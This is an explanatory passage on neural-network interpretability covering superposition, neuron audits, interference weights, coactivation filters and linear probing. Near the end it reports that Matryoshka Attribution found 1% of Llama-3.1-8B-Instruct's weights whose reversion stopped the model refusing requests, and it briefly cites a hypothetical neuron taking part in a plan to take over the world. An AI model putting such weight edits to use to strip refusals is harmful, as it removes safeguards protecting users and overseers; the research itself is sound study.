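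A network can have mixed neurons without being in superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, in the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Both neurons are mixed because they respond to both features, but the network isn't in superposition because it has no more features than neurons. A later neuron with incoming weights of 4/3 and −2/3 gets a total of 1 from the first feature and 0 from the second, so it responds only to the first. Superposition still became the leading explanation for mixed neurons, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features that could serve as nodes in place of neurons.

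### Another look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

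These examples conflict with the report that only cats and cars excite the neuron. The method may explain part of the difference, since a synthesised image shows what excites a neuron most, and a pool table might excite it only moderately. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata clarified, in a revision of 30 October, that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that they share the V shape. *Zoom In* also listed cat legs among the things that excite the neuron, and the pointed faces and corners don't obviously explain those. It is easy to find a description that fits images one has already seen, so a better test would be to predict the neuron's response to new images, including V shapes without a cat or car and cats without a visible V.

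Cammarata's second correction is about the car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread across dog neurons. When he and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019, they thought it stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron should have incoming weights that combine the dog neurons in the right proportions, but Cammarata now says that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no published second example.

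His third argument comes from training new networks. Researchers who first studied InceptionV1 could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that have since become common, and he now finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is evidence against the idea that the original neurons were mixed because the network had too few of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

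This is his strongest evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it rests on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, and it comes from an improved network rather than the original. To address the original design, he retrained it and followed its hardest-to-interpret neurons through training. He found that they had come to respond to too wide a range of related things, rather than to unrelated things.

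### Recursive generalization

In what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron first learns to detect one thing, then something related to it, then something related to that. In his main example, a language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

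Superposition and recursive generalization can both make a neuron respond to a puzzling mix of things. Under superposition, a network puts two things in one neuron because they seldom occur together, so knowing one gives a researcher almost no information about the other. Under recursive generalization, by contrast, each response should lead to the next. But a person can invent a chain between almost any two things. Researchers can guard against this by following the neuron during training, because the links have to appear in the right order.

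Sometimes the form of the input hides the connection between the things a neuron responds to. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to some web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr", which the researcher had missed because he couldn't read the encoding.

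Cammarata lists bad tools, bad explanations, poor learning and superposition itself as other possible causes of puzzling neurons. But he claims superposition is rare enough for researchers to study neurons without first converting them into something else.

### The new audits

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning.

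His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have a single main job, often with smaller offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that nobody can yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron can't be negative, so it has only one side. The neurons in Qwen models have two sets of incoming weights instead of one, which give two totals, the gate g and the up value u. The neuron's activation is

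a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The SiLU function is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u = 3 and about −5.3 when u = −3. With g = −2, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of u give only −0.7 and 0.7.

A neuron's negative activations push the residual stream in the opposite direction from its positive ones. Text about one subject may produce large positive activations while text about another produces large negative ones. So "90% of poles have one main job" doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do, because each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and some of those neurons would have a different job at each.

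Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single thing. A Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One can count these weak responses as extensions of the neuron's main meaning or as separate meanings. When he examined small sets of neurons more closely and looked only at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He kept an overall percentage because early reviewers felt lost without one.

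### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

| Source of figure | Model | What was counted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation predicts over half of the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata's sample | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

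It is tempting to read these figures as progress from 1.7% to 90%, but thezvi points out that they don't measure the same thing.

The first two figures come from the same model, so the difference between them can't come from newer training methods or a larger network. It is also too large to be chance, since the sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points in each direction. The studies did differ in their labelling tools and in what they measured. The OpenAI test required numerical predictions of a neuron's activation, while the later audit checked whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron with one strong meaning and a long tail of weaker responses could fail the OpenAI test and pass the audit.

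The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units, neurons in the first case and poles in the second. GPT-2's nonlinearity hardly goes below zero, so its neurons have only one pole worth counting. The increase may reflect cleaner neurons in newer models, as Cammarata believes, but these figures don't isolate that effect. Repeating the 2023 test on the same 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, with current models writing the explanations, could show how much the better tools helped. Running that updated test on Qwen3-32B would then show how much the model matters.

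### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and reverse-engineered the modular addition network, finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the result significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

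Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. thezvi writes that the most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside interpretability, including some at OpenAI, while several specialists were lukewarm.

Cammarata had partly anticipated the objection about definitions. He thinks the reason closely related idioms in two languages share a neuron matters more than whether researchers count them as one thing or two. He suggests treating a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, since they presumably share the neuron because they are similar for the network's task.

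If this reply is right, a neuron can have more than one meaning, but its meanings belong together, which would make neurons much easier to study than arbitrary mixtures. A single label works well enough for the edges of a neuron that detects both "diy" and "do it yourself". But if a neuron detects cats and cars because of their shape, a researcher reading a neuron graph still needs to know whether a strong edge to a later neuron concerns the shape, the cats or the cars.

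### What a neuron responds to and what it does

A neuron's incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine its direct effect on the rest of the network. These two roles can have different descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. One neuron activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both prompts, it makes the token "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of the neuron's activations doesn't mention "John".

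OpenAI's 2023 test measured only what neurons respond to. Cammarata's word "job" suggests an effect on later parts of the network, but the audit of Qwen3-32B seems to have measured mainly responses too. He notes that his tool assessed a neuron using only the text before the point where it activated. This made the Titanic neuron appear to have unrelated jobs, when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

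The effects of neurons also support the case for them. An MLP neuron's outgoing weights are the same in every context, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.) The neuron's activation can change only the size and sign of its effect. That effect could still be mixed if the outgoing weights combined several concepts. In their first article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their work also provides a check from outside Goodfire, since it came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

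The 1% counts cases, not neurons, and requires both concepts to be present at once. It doesn't rule out a neuron that serves one purpose in one context and another elsewhere. Networks can make use of such neurons without confusion, as a small invented example shows. Let v be the activation of a V-shape neuron, and suppose that two later neurons read it along with detectors for wheels and fur:

car = ReLU(v + wheels − 1)

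cat = ReLU(v + fur − 1)

If the V-shape and wheels neurons are at 1 and the fur neuron is at 0, the car neuron's activation is 1 and the cat neuron's is 0. If fur is active instead of wheels, the car neuron's activation is 0 and the cat neuron's is 1. The V-shape neuron connects to both with a weight of 1, so its meaning in a given image depends on which other neurons are active. A researcher can see this in the weights, but only by looking at the other inputs to the car and cat neurons instead of following a single connection.

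### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines both sides of a neuron. Goodfire published it on 10 November 2026. Instead of repeating the audit of Qwen3-32B, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. They also replace the question of whether a neuron has one meaning, because the answer depends on what counts as a single concept.

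For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Two passages belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both, even when the passages look different. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

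They also tested how much of the model's behaviour depends on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its top 3% and bottom 3% of activations. This supports Cammarata's decision to give less weight to weak activations. However, average loss could change little even if some rare behaviour changed a lot.

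Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A model that had only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
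- Using the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. It would be harder if the description had to separate mentions of the Titanic from mentions of other ships. The second test is more demanding because it depends on the neuron's effect as well as its response, and a vague description would give poor simulated activations. The third test shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does.

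### From neurons to networks

Even perfect labels for individual neurons might not explain how a network uses those neurons. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a neuron for socks.

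The XOR network illustrates the same point on a small scale. Its two hidden neurons have clear labels, the count and AND, but neither label describes XOR. This network has only one pair of hidden neurons to consider, while GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs, and a behaviour may depend on many neurons at once.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls it highly speculative to think that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. That estimate can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing a neuron's main job requires much less understanding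 than knowing how a model produces its behaviour.

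## Why can a large weight mean nothing?

Even if every node in a neuron graph had a single meaning and a correct label, some of its edges would be misleading. The components share a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than there are components, so two unrelated components can have a large virtual weight between them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network represents five features in a plane, with their directions spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart. A later layer reads each feature along that feature's own direction. If every direction has length 1, the virtual weight from one feature to the reading of another is the cosine of the angle between them:

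| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Reading of 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| Reading of 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Reading of 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| Reading of 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

The five weights of 1 are the intended ones, and they connect each feature to its own reading. The ten weights of 0.309 connect neighbouring directions, and the ten of −0.809 connect directions 144 degrees apart. Those twenty weights come from geometry alone. Training can't set them to zero one at a time, because five directions in a plane have only ten coordinates in total, which determine all 25 weights.

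If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 followed by a ReLU turns them into 0.691 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest, so the output has the right feature on, but at reduced strength.

If features 1 and 3 are both on, each one's reading is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero. Feature 2 lies between them, so its reading is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618, and its output after the bias is 0.309. The network therefore misses both active features and gives a positive output for one that is off. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones, because they can activate a feature that should be off. That fits the case of one active feature, but here the negative overlap between features 1 and 3 also does harm by lowering both of their readings.

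Such errors are rare if features are seldom on together. Elhage and colleagues found overlapping arrangements under this condition. When they trained a small network on five features that were often on, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other.

In this example, a researcher could find the intended weights by keeping everything above 0.9, but only because the intended weights all have the same size. Suppose another neuron is meant to respond to feature 1 at half strength, so it reads 0.5 times that feature's direction. Its intended weight of 0.5 is smaller in magnitude than the unintended −0.809s in the table, so any size threshold low enough to keep the 0.5 also keeps the −0.809s.

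A weight can also be partly intended and partly a result of overlap between features. If a neuron reads features 1 and 2 at half strength each, its virtual weight from feature 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.655. The first term is the intended weight, and the second comes from feature 1's overlap with feature 2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the general case, in which every overlapping feature contributes to a virtual weight in proportion to the overlap.

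### Two definitions of interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) defines the unwanted part in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if training could adjust every connection between features separately. The 0.655 weight has an ideal value of 0.5, so its interference is 0.155. The second definition classifies each weight as a whole, by how removing it changes the model's loss. If removing the 0.655 weight makes predictions worse, the entire weight counts as real.

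Their note is informal and preliminary, but it shows several ways interference differs from intended structure. In one experiment, they trained a network to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The intended weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. With longer training, the intended weights agreed perfectly between runs, but the interference weights still didn't. A connection that appears in only one of two otherwise similar networks is therefore more likely to be an accident of how that network packed its features.

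In another experiment, the features were split into two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never on together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. A negative weight between two such features only pushes the reading of a feature that is already off further below zero, so training does little to shrink it. As a result, some of the largest weights can connect features that are never on together.

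In a one-layer language model from 2023, Olah and colleagues had seen that a feature for Base64 text had intended and interference weights of similar sizes, so size couldn't separate the two. They reproduced this overlap in the toy network by giving it a random circuit to imitate, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, instead of only having it pass each feature through.

### Expanding a small language model

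The researchers chose the circuit in these toy models, so they knew which weights were intended. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The transformer has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so every path between its nonlinearities is a fixed product of matrices.

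They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output from its input. They then calculated every virtual weight between the model's 4,096 tokens, 1,024 text positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 output logits. There are six families of these weights:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
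| Input to logit, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to input, setting where heads attend | 104.9 million |

An input here is a token or a position, and the connections that involve attention have a separate table for each head. The total is about 331 million weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count. For example, the direct connections from tokens to logits form a table of 16.8 million weights, but they come from two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total. As with the five features, training can't set each weight in the larger table separately.

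Adding back the transcoder's reconstruction error gives the expanded model the same outputs as the original. Turner and colleagues kept this error separate from the weights they scored.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use the second definition of interference, under which a weight is interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They measure irrelevance and harm separately. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

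To calculate effectiveness, they estimate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. Their estimate uses Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight w that leads directly to one token's logit, it reduces to

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

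where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The average runs over about 537 million tokens of text.

This formula shows why a large weight can have almost no effect. In an invented example, one weight is 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001, while another is 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. If s is 1, the first weight contributes about 0.000045 each time its source is active, and the second contributes 0.08, about 1,800 times as much.

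Helpfulness also depends on which token actually comes next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, measured in nats. For a weight leading directly to a logit, removing it changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if the target token comes next

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), if another token comes next

When p = 0.2, removing the weight of 1 raises the loss by about 0.865 nats if the target comes next and lowers it by about 0.135 nats if it doesn't. If the probability is always 0.2, the weight helps on average as long as the target follows more than 13.5% of the time. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to determine whether its average effect was positive. Calculating how much a weight helps also takes a lot of compute if the weight doesn't lead directly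 to a logit.

### "IN" and "utions"

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitalised titles of academic papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because "E" has a fairly high score on all three.

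The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it can only make the prediction worse. It does little damage because other paths push the score for "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top tokens are also plausible upper-case continuations.

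Both ends of this connection are tokens, so a badly chosen feature or a mixed neuron can't explain the confusing weight. Turner and colleagues conclude that it comes from compression, since there would be no reason for the weight to be large if training could set it independently of the others. Their model's loss was still falling when they stopped training, so further training might have reduced this weight. But the toy experiments suggest that interference in general wouldn't disappear, since it persisted in networks trained for longer.

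### When size is a good guide

Some large weights do mean what they appear to mean. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lead to tokens in Latin script, such as "European". These large weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

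For another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain near the top, mixed in with helpful ones.

A large weight can also be misleading because another path cancels it, as a third feature shows. This feature activates on new lines, mostly in blocks of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But position also affects the feature through attention, with an almost exactly opposite effect, so the two paths together add a roughly constant amount.

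The weights with the most effect on this feature come from new lines and other whitespace. The new-line token has a weak positive weight, while the other whitespace tokens have strong negative ones. Attention provides similar evidence of code for all of these tokens, but the negative weights mean that more evidence is needed to activate the feature on other whitespace. The feature therefore activates on new lines in code but hardly at all on other whitespace there. Someone looking only for the largest positive weights would miss this mechanism.

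A sample of 1,111 weights from across the model showed the same pattern. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. The least effective weights had almost no effect on loss, those in the middle included both helpful and harmful ones, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness is therefore a good way to find the most important weights, but not to tell helpful from harmful ones in the middle of the range.

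### Removing weights

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a graph small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on text they hadn't used for training. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, 70% by about 0.01, and 85% by about 0.07. The full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more.

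Removing 85% of the graph's weights still leaves about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing 99% would bring the count close to the original model's, but it badly damages the model.

A better score alone may not solve the problem, because a large share of weights seem to be truly helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the researchers found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The first figure is weak evidence by itself, since random error would make about half of a set of useless weights look helpful. But even when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent were helpful, which means tens of millions of weights in the full model.

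Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.43% is about 8 million weights, which might be manageable if each were easy to understand. However, the researchers can't find those weights without calculating helpfulness for the whole model. The figures also come from removing weights one at a time.

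Removing weights together can have a different effect from removing each one alone. For example, if two weights both raise the score of the correct token, either may be nearly enough alone, so removing one worsens the prediction only slightly but removing both worsens it a lot. The position weights in the new-line feature could show the opposite effect. Removing only the direct weights would upset their balance with the ones that act through attention, while removing both sets would take away little more than a constant.

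### Choosing different nodes

Turner and colleagues suspect that no score for individual weights will do much better than effectiveness. They think the main obstacle is the choice of nodes, because the same model can have many important connections in one basis and few in another. They suggest grouping tokens, for example by language or part of speech, which might reveal that word endings lead to new words.

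Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word, 1,000 can begin one, and each token in the first group makes every token in the second more likely by the same amount (these numbers are also invented). In a graph of tokens, this simple rule takes a million weights. All of them are helpful, so no filter should remove any. Adding one node for "a word has ended" and another for "a new word begins" reduces the rule to 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first node, one between the two nodes, and 1,000 out of the second.

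The researchers also note that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably are too. Better features and heads could make the graph sparser. They hope such a basis exists but haven't found one. Their measurements would let them recognise it, because most of its virtual weights would be ineffective or harmful and the few others would be readable.

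### Coactivation in larger models

Measuring the effect of every virtual weight is impractical in a large model. Ten million features form 100 trillion ordered pairs, and Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, according to the 2025 note on toy models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that many virtual weights go unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect are never active together.

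This suggests a cheaper approach, which is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often, and how strongly, its source and target are active together. Anthropic's researchers used two versions:

ERA = V × average of (source activation if the target is active, otherwise 0)

TWERA = V × average of (source activation × target activation) ÷ average target activation

ERA stands for expected residual attribution, and TWERA is its target-weighted version. Suppose a target feature is active on 2% of tokens, with an activation of 3, and the source feature is active on half of those tokens, with an activation of 2. If the virtual weight V between them is 0.5, ERA is 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01 and TWERA is 0.5 × 0.06 ÷ 0.06 = 0.5. For another pair with a virtual weight of 5, both scores are 0 if the two features are never active together. TWERA is also less biased against rare targets. If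 the target and its overlap with the source were both ten times rarer, ERA would fall to 0.001 but TWERA would still be 0.5.

These scores can miss inhibition. Suppose a source contributes −5 to a target whose total would otherwise be 4. The target's total becomes −1 and its activation is 0, so the two features are never active together and both scores are 0, even though the weight turned the target off. To avoid this error, Turner and colleagues measure the effectiveness of weights into features by comparing the target's activation with and without the weight, even when the target is off.

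Olah and colleagues tested similar scores in their toy model, where they could calculate each weight's effect on the loss. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit a filter kept than when they counted how many of the real weights it kept. A filter can remove many real weights without losing much performance if those weights matter little.

TWERA has also helped explain what features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a language model that both activate on the word "green" and have similar projections onto the vocabulary. TWERA shows that one leads mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the other leads to features for naming colours. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the colour-naming feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the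 hexadecimal feature had no effect. When they asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing the hexadecimal feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then tested ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that feature first. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only passages that strongly activate each feature. Adding vocabulary projections improved the score slightly, to 0.446, and adding the features with the highest TWERA scores instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. The connections add useful information, but ten groups is a small test and the predictions are still poor.

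### Filters bring data back in

Virtual weights are computed directly from the model file, but all of these filters require running the model on text. ERA and TWERA use activations, effectiveness also uses output probabilities, and helpfulness uses the correct next tokens as well. Finding interference by training a second network requires training data. A filtered graph therefore describes the connections that matter on a particular dataset.

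The same weight can be harmful on some data and helpful on other data. In the five-feature example, the weight of 0.309 from feature 1 to feature 2 is harmful when only feature 1 is on. But when both are on, it raises the reading of feature 2 to 1.309, and the bias brings the output back to exactly 1. When feature 2 is on alone, the output is 0.691. The overlap is therefore an advantage if the two features usually occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that networks can exploit correlations in this way. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accordingly measures interference from both the directions of features and their use in the data.

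Another approach is to train a mask that selects which weights to keep, as Olah and colleagues suggest. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns to rank components by importance by repeatedly keeping a random number of them and adjusting their scores to preserve a chosen behaviour. Because this method tests components together, it can account for weights that duplicate or cancel each other. In one experiment, the researchers used it to find 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Returning those weights to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests while preserving its capabilities. But the ranking still depends on the prompts and on the behaviour the researchers choose to preserve or change.

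Filtering can also remove connections that matter on unusual inputs. Interference weights are a real part of the network, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. If features 1 and 3 never occur together in a dataset, a filter based on that data can discard the weights of −0.809 between them, but deliberately turning both features on will still make the network output feature 2. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore interference when studying whether a model's goals are the intended ones, but they say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

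## What can a probe establish that weights cannot, and the reverse?

Filtering a neuron graph adds data to an analysis that began with weights alone, whereas probing uses data from the start. The researcher names a property in advance, such as whether a request is harmful, and looks for the components that represent it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with reverse engineering, which starts from a network's components and tries to find the role of each.

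### Training a linear probe

The researcher first collects and labels inputs with and without the property. They then run the network on each input and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and bias b, so that

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

is close to 1 when the activations x come from an input with the property and close to 0 otherwise. Suppose w is (2, −1) and b is −1. Activations of (1.5, 0.5) get a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is 0.82. Activations of (0.5, 1) get a score of −1, so p is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe detects the property in the first case only.

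Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs it wasn't trained on, preferably including some of a different kind. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a completely reversed ranking.

What a probe learns to detect depends partly on which inputs without the property are in its training data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the training data consists only of people's names, the probe may learn to detect anything political. If it consists of politicians' names and random words, the probe may learn to detect people, because few random words name a person. In both cases, the probe can do well on held-out data from the same collection.

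### Controls

A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

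| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech but much better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps with both tasks.

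*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind these controls. It describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags even though other tests suggested it was unusually selective. Each random tag depends only on the word, and a network's activations usually carry information about the word's identity. High accuracy on the control task can therefore come partly from the activations, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task on its own.

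Controls work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

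### Information that a network doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the activations carry some information. The rest of the network may not use that information, as with the probe for OR in the XOR network. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses information by removing it and measuring how the network's predictions changed.

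They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the direction it reads from the activations:

x′ = x − (w · x) w / (w · w)

For example, if x is (3, 2) and the probe's weights w are (1, 1), then x′ is (3, 2) − 2.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the dot product of w and x′ is 0. Another probe may still find the property in a different direction, so they repeated the process until no new linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

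Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
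| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

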